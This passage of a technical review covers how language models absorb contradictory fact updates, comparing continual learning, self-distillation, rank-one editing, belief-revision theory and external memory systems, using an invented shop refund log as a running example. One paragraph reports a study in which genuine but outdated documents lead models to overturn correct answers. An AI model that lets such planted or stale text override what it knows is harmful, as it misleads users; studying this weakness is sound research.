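|---|---|---|---|
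| x2 only | −1 and 1 | −0.69 and −0.02 | −1 and about 1 |
| x2 and the outdated x1 | 0 and 1 | −0.19 and 0.29 | about 1 and 1 |

Replay and GEM both work in this example if someone removes the outdated item first. Otherwise, replay produces a compromise and GEM blocks the update. A developer who measured only retention would rate GEM's result as perfect.

Few continual-learning methods include a way to find the outdated item. Clemente and colleagues classified 25 earlier approaches and found conflict detection in only one, Lee and colleagues' work on bias. Clemente's group also argues that EWC suits language models poorly because it depends on clear boundaries between tasks, which a stream of facts lacks, but they didn't test EWC on contradictions.

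A theoretical analysis by Hiratani (2024) found that tasks with similar inputs but dissimilar outputs led to catastrophic results for both retention and transfer. A contradictory update is an extreme case of this. The analysis also found that penalties based on the Fisher matrix robustly improved retention, but this is only a partial success if the retained answers include the one that should change.

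### Letting the model write its own answers

A model fine-tuned on somebody else's text learns the writer's style, length and format along with the facts, and this may damage abilities unrelated to the update. In self-distillation, the training signal instead comes from the model itself after it has seen the new information.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees a demonstration of a good answer and an instruction to respond in its own words. The student writes an answer. At each token of that answer, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to every possible next token, and it then changes the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions. After each step, the teacher's weights move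 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

The method assumes that the teacher is right and close to the original model. On a test of software-tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. According to the *RL's Razor* experiments, a smaller divergence should mean less forgetting.

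The researchers trained separate copies of the model on science questions, tool use and medical questions, then tested them on six older benchmarks. The original model averaged 65.5% on those:

| New task | New-task accuracy, plain fine-tuning | New-task accuracy, self-distillation | Older benchmarks, plain fine-tuning | Older benchmarks, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
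| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Much of the difference came from an instruction-following benchmark. Plain fine-tuning on science cut that score from 74.3% to 35.3%, while self-distillation reduced it only to 66.8%. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation, but under plain fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began.

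Self-distillation also taught new facts well. The training material was Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Under strict grading, self-distillation reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for plain fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. The teacher needed a worked answer as well as the article; with the article alone, accuracy was only 75%.

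Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning and four times as long to train. It also depends on the model being able to learn from its prompt. On science, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with plain fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text to refer to. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a related 2026 paper, also found that distillation balanced learning and retention better than fine-tuning did, on three models and two subject areas.

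None of the disasters contradicted anything the model had already learned, so these results don't show how well self-distillation handles a changed fact. Suppose the student gives the museum's old closing day, Monday, 94% of the time, while the teacher is given a notice of the change and answers Tuesday with 95% probability. The student rarely writes "Tuesday", which would be a problem for reinforcement learning, but it can still learn the new day because the algorithm compares the probabilities of all seven days. The relative probabilities of Monday and Tuesday still have to change about as much as they would in ordinary fine-tuning, so any advantage would come from leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

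Another possible difficulty is that once the student has written "Monday", the teacher has to continue a sentence that it would have started differently. It may go along with the mistake or contradict it. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), which applies self-distillation to counterfactual edits, checks for a similar failure called epistemic dissonance, in which the model states the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it.

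The most relevant results so far come from tests on facts invented by O'Neill and colleagues, where self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Self-distillation therefore isn't reliably better when facts conflict.

It can also fail without any conflict between facts. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, SDPO, whose teacher is given feedback instead of a demonstration. They trained models with either SDPO or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher did better at first, reaching 56.4% in maths against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its maths score was 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was only 9.9%. A version whose teacher moved 5% towards the student at every step collapsed after the third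 task. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to a feedback loop. The student copies the teacher's behaviour, the teacher's weights then follow the student's, and any error comes back as a training target for every word. In a separate test on maths alone, training with the fast-moving teacher gave a score of 34.4% on hard competition problems. Updating the teacher by the same amount overall, but only once every ten steps, raised this to 55.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a slowly moving teacher worked better than a frozen one, so the best schedule probably depends on the task.

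SDPO also hurt performance most on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. The linear model shows the same pattern when data is consistent. *iSDFT* (2026) gives another reason for caution about self-distillation. It describes Shenfeld and colleagues' version as a "maximum-plasticity choice", because training pushes the student to the teacher's answer instead of stopping at a compromise between that answer and its own.

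### Editing one fact at a time

Model editors such as ROME treat a matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a kind of lookup table that turns a key, k, into a value, Wk. The key is the layer's internal activity at the last word of the subject, such as "States" in "the United States". The editor first uses gradient descent to find a new value, v, that would make the model give the desired answer. It then has to make the matrix produce v for that key. The simplest way is

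new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Like the linear model's update, this one multiplies an error by an input. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, which is where ROME (rank-one model editing) gets its name.

Other keys that overlap with k would also get new values. ROME reduces this by replacing kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ and k·k with k·C⁻¹k, where C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. The edit then avoids directions that are common among other keys. In the two-item model, if x2 accounts for nearly all of C, reversing x1 moves the weights from (1, 0.5) almost to (−1, 2). A rank-one edit can therefore make the repair that plain training and EWC did not, provided C is a good summary of the keys to protect.

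Clemente and colleagues tried ROME and MEMIT, which can make many edits together, on their contradictory facts. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated facts and the second is accuracy on the edited ones:

| Editor | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 89.1% / 24.0% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 15.2% / 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% / 0% | 97.6% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

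Neither editor learned the new facts while keeping the old ones. But ROME succeeded in 98% of single edits in Holmov and colleagues' experiments, so its score of 24% after ten edits suggests that this setup suited it badly. MEMIT's failure to make even ten edits suggests the same.

### Why long sequences of edits collapse

An editor that works well once can still ruin a model after a few hundred edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the growth of the edited weights. A basic editor protects the original keys each time but does not protect the keys it has edited since, so the changes accumulate and the edited layers drift further and further from the rest of the model.

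The growth of the weights has proven upper limits. For editors that ignore past edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. For later editors, which also protect the keys of past edits, it rises with the logarithm of that number. These worst-case limits assume that the keys and the required corrections stay bounded. That assumption fails near a collapse, because larger weights produce larger keys and corrections, which in turn lead to larger changes to the weights. With a version of MEMIT that protects past keys, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, and editing success and general language ability fell sharply.

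Making all the edits together is much safer, but real facts don't arrive together. Liu and colleagues derive a sequential editor that gives the same weights as one joint calculation. It starts from MEMIT's objective, which balances the error on the edits against the error on the original keys. The solution depends on the edits only through two sums:

A = λ₁ Σ kkᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁ Σ rkᵀ

edited weights = W₀ + BA⁻¹

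W₀ is the original matrix, K₀ contains the original keys, r = v − W₀k is the correction that an edit requires, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. When a new edit arrives, the editor adds its terms to the sums and calculates the weights. Under the same assumptions as before, the growth of the weights has a fixed limit regardless of the number of edits.

Liu and colleagues report results for 10,000 edits made one at a time. These are for the version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, with facts from CounterFact:

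| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Edited facts, reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated prompts (locality) | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

CounterFact edits replace true answers with false ones, so many of them contradict what the model has learned. The model still scored 70.5% on general knowledge after 10,000 of these edits, which is good evidence that contradictory updates don't have to destroy unrelated abilities. It is more doubtful whether the model learned the edited facts in a useful way, since it gave the new answer to only about half the reworded prompts.

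The locality score of 11.3% is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues define locality as preserving the original output for unrelated inputs, so an unedited model should score 100%, and 11.3% would mean severe damage. But if the score instead measures whether answers are correct, the unedited model might also have scored low. The steady results on general knowledge make the second reading plausible, and scoring the unedited model on the same prompts would show which reading is right.

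The guarantee applies only to one edited layer, or to several layers edited independently. When a change to an early layer alters the keys of a later one, the result can differ from that of a joint calculation, although Liu and colleagues report that the method still works well. Rounding errors can also accumulate. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) criticises datasets in which the new answer is a random substitute. Such edits can be implausible, and what a model has already learned about the substitute can distort the test.

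### Changing a fact and changing it back

Editing ten thousand different facts doesn't test what happens when a later edit reverses an earlier one. Li and colleagues (2023) built two benchmarks for such conflicts: ConflictEdit, which makes edits that clash logically, and RoundEdit, which changes a fact and then restores it. According to Clemente and colleagues' summary of the results, editing methods had difficulty with reversed relationships and with rules that combine several facts, and edits could irreversibly distort a model's knowledge.

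In the two-item model, reversing an edit can leave an error behind. The weights start at (1, 0.5), where both outputs are 1. Editing x1 to −1 with the simplest rank-one formula changes the weights to (−1, 0.5), and repairing x2 in the same way changes them to (−0.28, 1.46). Restoring x1 to 1 then changes them to (1, 1.46). Both targets are back to their original value of 1, but the last edit has moved the output at x2 to 1.77. Without the repair to x2, the second edit to x1 would have exactly undone the first.

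An editor that accounts for all past edits avoids some of this but handles reversals poorly, because it sums over the edits regardless of order and so gives the latest one no priority. Suppose the museum moves its closing day to Tuesday and later to Wednesday. The two edits have the same key but different values, and if the editor gives little weight to the original keys, the result is close to the average of the two values. If the second edit instead restored Monday, the matrix's output would be about halfway between those for Monday and Tuesday. This follows from the formula, but Liu and colleagues' main experiments don't test it.

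The same thing can happen to compatible facts. Because the key comes from the subject's last word, edits to a museum's closing day and to its director can have nearly the same key but require different values. The update then has to be a compromise between the two. Dong, Shen and Xia proposed a version of MEMIT in 2025 to deal with such collisions.

Because A and B are sums, the developer can undo the Tuesday edit by subtracting its kkᵀ and rkᵀ terms, each multiplied by λ₁, from them. The formula then gives the weights the model would have had without that edit, and the developer can add the Wednesday edit without averaging the two. To do this, the developer must have kept k and r for the Tuesday edit and must know that the Wednesday edit replaces it.

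## Logging updates and reconciling conflicts

A developer can keep an update log that records each thing she teaches a model, along with its source, date, evidence, scope (the places, times and people the claim covers) and any earlier record it replaces. Reconciling conflicting records means deciding which one holds, and where, before the model trains on them or answers from them.

### Five records about refunds

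Suppose a chain of shops uses a model to answer customers' questions. Its log contains these invented records about how long customers have to return goods:

| Record | Date logged | Source | Claim | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 January 2025 | Head office | 30 days from purchase | All purchases | Signed policy |
| 2 | 16 February 2026 | Head office | 14 days from purchase | Purchases from 1 March 2026 | Signed policy |
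| 3 | 2 March 2026 | Manager for Wales | 30 days from purchase | Shops in Wales during 2026 | Head office's written approval |
| 4 | 9 April 2026 | Customer in a chat | 60 days | Not stated | None |
| 5 | 20 April 2026 | Website team | 14 days from delivery | Online orders from 1 March 2026 | Published help page |

The developer first looks for records that contain different claims about overlapping cases. For each conflict, the developer can replace the old claim, limit each claim to its own context, keep both as disputed, reject one, or ask a person.

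Record 2 replaces record 1 only for purchases from 1 March. Someone who bought a coat on 20 February still has 30 days, so record 1 has to stay in the log. Record 3 is an exception for Wales and leaves record 2 in force elsewhere. The developer rejects record 4, because a customer can't set the policy and offered no evidence. The claim is still worth noting, because if ten more customers mention 60 days, one of the shops may be displaying the wrong sign.

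Records 2 and 5 are harder to reconcile because a parcel may arrive a week after the purchase, and both claims come from the company. The developer marks them as disputed and asks head office. In the meantime, an online customer has at least 14 days from purchase under either record.

The reconciled records produce this training set:

| Question | Answer | Records used |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a coat I bought in Leeds on 10 April 2026? | 14 days from purchase | 2 |
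| What if I bought it in Leeds on 20 February 2026? | 30 days from purchase | 1 |
| What if I bought it in Cardiff on 10 April 2026? | 30 days from purchase | 3 |
| What was the refund period in 2025? | 30 days from purchase | 1 |
| Someone told me I have 60 days in Leeds. Is that right? | No, 14 days for purchases from 1 March 2026 | 2 and 4 |
| What if I ordered it online on 10 April 2026? | At least 14 days from purchase; head office is confirming whether the period starts at delivery | 2 and 5 |

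Without reconciliation, the model would train on five answers to nearly the same question: 30, 14, 30, 60 and 14 days. A real training set would also need each example worded in many ways, because O'Neill and colleagues' model learned poorly from repeated statements.

The developer probably shouldn't train the last answer into the weights. Head office may settle the matter next week, and they would then have to train the model to contradict an answer it had just learned. The model could instead look up disputed or short-lived rules in the log when a customer asks. It could also look up the Welsh exception, which ends in December.

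### Truth maintenance and belief revision

Information derived from a record can remain after the record is replaced. Suppose the shop's staff used record 1 to write a standard reply telling customers that they can return presents bought on 20 December until 19 January. The reply doesn't contain the number 30, so a search for the old 30-day refund period would miss it.

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system dealt with this problem by storing the reasons for each belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how it works. A belief is IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. Justifications link each belief to the beliefs that support it. If two beliefs contradict each other, the system follows these links back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws as few assumptions as needed to restore consistency.

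In the refund example, the standard reply would go OUT once record 1 no longer covered new purchases. A version for Welsh shops would stay IN during 2026 because record 3 also supports it. Johan de Kleer's later design (1986) labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it depends on, so conclusions from several contexts can coexist.

Recent memory systems also use truth maintenance. *PACMI* (2026) applies it to memories written in ordinary language, and keeps replaced records because they still correctly answer questions about the past. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes reviewing everything that depends on a changed source, plus anything that failed an earlier check, so that unfinished repairs aren't overlooked.

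Finding the claims affected by a retraction is easy once someone has recorded the dependencies between claims. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that its checker, when given the correct dependencies, found every affected claim, including those affected indirectly. Identifying the dependencies is harder. In *PACMI*'s benchmark, annotators supply them, and inferring them from the raw text remains future work.

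The theory of belief revision asks what a reasoner should give up in order to accept something new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, two of its founders had earlier studied changes in legal codes, which raise the same questions as a refund policy. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, analysed two operations, contraction, which removes a sentence from a set of beliefs, and revision, which introduces one. The standard AGM theory, named after their initials, connects the two:

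K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To add a new sentence p to a set of old beliefs K, the reasoner first removes whatever in K implies that p is false (K ÷ ¬p), then adds p and its consequences.

Suppose a company believes that every one of its shops gives 14 days and that the Cardiff branch is one of its shops. It then learns that Cardiff gives 30. It could keep the first belief and conclude that the branch isn't its own, or keep the second and give up the general rule. Both options are logically consistent, so the theory needs something besides logic to choose between them. A log can help, because record 3 shows that head office approved an exception.

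Under the standard theory, revision always accepts the new sentence. A company that applied it to record 4 would end up with a 60-day refund period in its records as true, so the company has to reject bad claims before revising anything. The theory also treats belief as all or nothing, so it can't represent a claim as 70% likely. Bayesian theories can, because they assign probabilities to beliefs and update them as evidence arrives.

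### What the weights don't supply

Truth maintenance requires recorded reasons, and belief revision requires a set of beliefs and a preference among them. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that current editing methods give a language model neither. An edit usually consists of an input and an output, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. An editing method given records 2 and 4 in this form couldn't distinguish a signed policy from a customer's guess.

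Ordinary training gives a model no obvious procedure for revising its beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and preference training uses a fixed set of labels, so a model can do well at both without working out the consequences of new information. Hase and colleagues see no reason to expect that a few gradient steps towards one new answer will also produce the other changes that answer implies.

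They tested this with a model trained from scratch on sentences about an artificial world based on Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate exactly how much each probability should change after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. The artificial data was much simpler than real text, but that should have made revision easier.

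A language model can express uncertainty about a disputed record through its probabilities or in words. If it gives "from purchase" and "from delivery" 50% each and samples its answers, each online customer gets one confident answer at random. The shop wants the model to say that head office hasn't decided. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit can change one kind of uncertainty without changing the other.

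There is some evidence that training can encode the reliability of sources in a model's weights. Hase and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes learned more from data that had proved useful for predicting later data. A developer might encourage this by including the source and date in each training example. But models often rely on poor signals of trustworthiness when they answer from documents, so it would be risky to let them rank the sources.

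### Keeping corrections outside the weights

Another approach leaves the weights alone and consults the corrections when a question arrives. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each correction as text. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second small model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

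On a difficult question-answering test with ten corrections, SERAC correctly answered 91% of the questions that the corrections should have affected, compared with 32% for fine-tuning. It changed 2.8% of the answers that should have stayed the same, while fine-tuning changed 10.9%. Most of SERAC's errors came from misjudging which questions a correction applied to.

SERAC gives the same result whether the corrections arrive together or one at a time. This is convenient, but it means that their order can't affect which one it applies. If the memory contained both of head office's policies, a question about refunds would match both, and the classifier might well select the old one, so the developer would still have to reconcile the records first.

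*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that stores corrections inside the network without changing its weights. GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer. Each entry contains the layer's input for a corrected question (the key), a trained replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. If a new question produces an input within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE uses that entry's replacement.

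If a new correction falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the answer is different, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. This could separate Leeds from Cardiff, provided the layer represents the two questions differently. It works badly when a fact has changed. If the same question arrives with a new answer, the distance is zero, so the published rule sets both radii to zero. Neither entry then applies, and the system returns the original model's answer.

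In one test, GRACE used only 137 keys to make 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model. The edited model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, and its score on the original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. With fine-tuning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.56. The model edited with GRACE took 1.32 times as long to answer as the unedited model. Correcting one answer with GRACE also doesn't update other answers that should change as a result. If someone changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the previous pandemic won't change.

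Many AI agents keep their memories as text and copy the relevant parts into the prompt. Some store every version of a fact and leave the model to choose between them each time it uses the fact. Others overwrite the old version, so they can't recover it if the new one is wrong. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) proposes P-Mem, which picks the current version as soon as an update arrives but keeps the old ones, linking each to the version that replaced it.

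P-Mem has separate operations for replacing a value, recording a competing value, marking the current value as wrong, withdrawing it and settling a dispute. These cover most of the refund log, but none of them rejects an unreliable new claim such as record 4. The closest operation would record it as a competing value, which would mark a signed policy as disputed because one customer disagreed with it.

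Other systems choose between versions by applying rules in order:

- *LatticeMind* (2026) prefers stronger evidence, then the more recent claim, and asks a language model only if both are tied.
- *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) prefers a team's memories to an individual's, then valid memories to outdated ones, then the most recently maintained.
- *Memanto* (2026) stops before storing a contradiction and asks the agent to replace the old memory, retain it, or keep both with a flag for human review.

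These rules can give different answers. If the shop used recency alone, then once record 4 arrived, the model would tell every customer that they had 60 days. Comparing strength of evidence before recency prevents this. But if *LatticeMind* treated the signed policy and the published help page as equally strong evidence, it would choose the help page because it is newer, even though head office hadn't agreed to the change.

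Sometimes conflicting information has no single right version. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests 541 such cases, in which a person's habits, preferences or sources conflict. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the memory collections that contained a conflict. *MemConflict* (2026) scores each type of conflict differently. The system has to give the old and new values of a changed fact in the right order, recognise that the claims in a standing contradiction are incompatible, and identify the right circumstances for a preference that depends on them.

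### When the model can see both versions

Finding the latest record doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this on a list of 455 numbered statements in which higher numbers replaced lower ones. They asked a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model 100 questions. For each question, a keyword search selected the most relevant statements, up to a total length limit, and always included the newest relevant one.

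Accuracy fell from 45% with a 64-token limit to 32% with a 512-token limit. Most of the errors were on the 74 questions that had both an old and a new answer, where accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. Both answers were already present at the lowest limit, so the extra text must have made it harder to choose between them. On a longer list, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% between the same two limits.

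The researchers then isolated the effect of the outdated statement. They gave the model four statements, the newest one and three unrelated ones, and it answered all 74 questions correctly. When they swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated one, accuracy fell to 44.6%. For Qwen3, with 14 billion weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%. Whenever the swap made an answer wrong, the model had given the outdated value, even though the prompt explained the numbering.

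This is strong evidence that an outdated statement does more harm than an irrelevant one of the same length, at least in these two models. It doesn't prove that the models failed to track the order of the statements, because they may instead have given answers learned in training. The new statements were often false, such as one naming Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old ones were often true. Repeating the test with invented people would show how much the training data affected the results.

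Models can also err in the other direction, by trusting outdated documents over their own correct answers. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and asked them again with a genuine but outdated document. Llama then answered 30% of them wrong, and Qwen 37%. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

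For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the old advice was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models' choices changed only modestly. But when the prompt also gave the date on which the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A log should therefore record when a claim expires as well as when someone made it.

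Listing the candidates before choosing also helps. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, used statements from the same benchmark as Poikarayil and colleagues. They had GPT-4o mini list every statement that matched the question, with its number, and then chose the one with the highest number. On the longest history, about 262,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Accuracy there was the same whether a program or the language model made the final choice, so most of the benefit came from making the list.

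Qin and Lu found that choosing a version on arrival matters more as revisions accumulate. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a household simulation in which objects kept moving. After one move, P-Mem and a system that searched the raw messages were both 100% accurate. After eight moves, P-Mem stayed at 100%, while the other system fell to 25%. Numbering the messages raised this to 64%, and presenting only the relevant messages in the right order raised it to 94%. The model could therefore read the history well enough but had trouble putting it in order.

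The results are much weaker for natural conversation. Reddy and Challaram's method answered 26 of 45 questions about updated facts correctly, compared with 29 for a direct answer. P-Mem's written records gave 53% accuracy, and a third of the answers on replaced facts were outdated. People often mention a change in passing, so the system missed some updates. It also filed the same fact under different names. When a larger model extracted the facts, the system spread 20,141 facts across 18,050 headings, so few new values were filed with the ones they replaced.

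A system can also mistake separate facts for conflicting ones. When Qin and Lu removed apparently outdated messages before the model answered, it gave fewer outdated answers about changed facts. But its accuracy fell from 29% to 15% on questions such as how many films a user had watched, because messages about separate films looked like corrections of one fact.

### Undoing an update

An external memory that keeps old values can undo mistaken updates. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, a wrong update replaced a correct location, and a later message retracted the update without repeating the correct location. P-Mem, which keeps old values, recovered the correct location every time, while a version that deleted them never did.

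Weights are harder to restore. The simplest way is to save a checkpoint before each update and go back to it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This discards every update made since the checkpoint, so the developer has to use the log to find the good ones and repeat them. Restoring a checkpoint may not bring back the old behaviour. Dvorackova (2026) notes in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies.

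Removing an adapter undoes a single update. With several adapters, this works cleanly only if the developer trained each without the others, because an adapter trained while another was active may depend on it.

The two-item model, which started with weights of (1, 0.5), shows why. Reversing the first item changed the weights by (−2, 0), and repairing the second changed them by (0.72, 0.96). If the developer then learns that the reversal was a mistake and subtracts (−2, 0), the weights become (1.72, 1.46). The outputs are then 1.72 and 2.2 when both should be 1, because the repair still compensates for a reversal that has been removed. Restoring the first checkpoint gives the right outputs immediately.

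Merging makes this worse. A developer who adds an adapter into the weights without keeping a copy has only the combined weights, and the log entry records what she taught the model but not how the weights changed. If many records went into the same training run, no separate change exists for each one. She could train the model on the opposite of the mistaken record, but that would be another contradictory update, with the same risk to everything else. Logging also can't undo the effects of answers that customers have already acted on or another developer has used to train a different model.

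### Training on the reconciled records

The tests of choosing and restoring versions all used memories stored outside the weights, but some studies have tried parts of the procedure in training. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model trained on old and new versions may memorise both without resolving the conflict. Its method puts some of what the model already knows about a subject before each new text and trains the model only on the new text. This gives the model the old version as context, somewhat like a log entry that names the record it replaces.

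*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) trains an adapter on successive dated facts, such as a company's chief executives over time. It finds that learning the new facts trades off against keeping the historical ones, and that forgetting increases with the number of training examples. Clemente and colleagues call for systems that detect conflicts and handle them appropriately, but tested only detection.

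None of these studies keeps a log, reconciles it and then trains on the result. A full test could give two copies of a model the same stream of conflicting records. One copy would train on the records as they arrived, and the other on the reconciled set. Researchers would then ask both copies about current rules, past rules, exceptions and unrelated facts. A third copy, with its weights unchanged, would answer the same questions from the log, which would show whether training was worth the effort.

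Reconciliation would very likely improve the answers about refunds, since the second copy would never receive the 60-day claim as a fact. Whether it would protect unrelated knowledge is less clear. If the model already answers "30 days", an update to "14 days" contradicts that answer, however carefully the developer chose the update. Reconciliation would reduce the number of contradictions, but in Clemente and colleagues' experiments, ten contradictions did as much damage as a thousand.

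Adding the scope might help more. The model has probably never learned to answer "How long do I have to return a coat bought in Leeds on 10 April 2026?" confidently, so the update may be closer to a novel one. That depends on whether the model represents it as a new question or as the old one with a few extra words.

### Costs

The log takes little space. SERAC uses about 3 kilobytes for each correction, so a million corrections would need 3 gigabytes. Checkpoints are much larger. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and saving one every week for a year would take 728 gigabytes. A memory of corrections can grow without limit, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to reproduce the whole system's answers and then emptying the memory. However, this would put the corrections into the weights, where they are harder to remove.

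Privacy conflicts with never deleting anything. Record 4 came from a customer's chat, and the log may contain the customer's name and purchases. If the customer asks for these to be deleted, the shop could erase the text and keep only the record number and the decision, but it could then no longer check or restore the claim. If the model has already trained on the chat, erasing the log entry doesn't change the weights.

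A log also gives an error more influence if it comes from a high-ranking source. Suppose someone at head office types 41 days instead of 14. The record has a signature, a date and the highest authority, so if a shop assistant noticed the mistake and reported it, the system would reject the report under the same rules it used to reject the customer's claim. Such a report should at least lead someone to check the policy.

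Reviewing flagged conflicts takes time. In the earlier example, a conflict detector flagged 590 of 10,000 statements, but only 95 were real conflicts. At three minutes each, reviewing all 590 would take almost 30 hours. The reviewer also needs the authority to decide. A developer can tell that records 2 and 5 conflict, but only head office can say when the 14 days begin. If two groups of users want different kinds of answer, nobody has made a mistake, and the log should record which group holds which preference.
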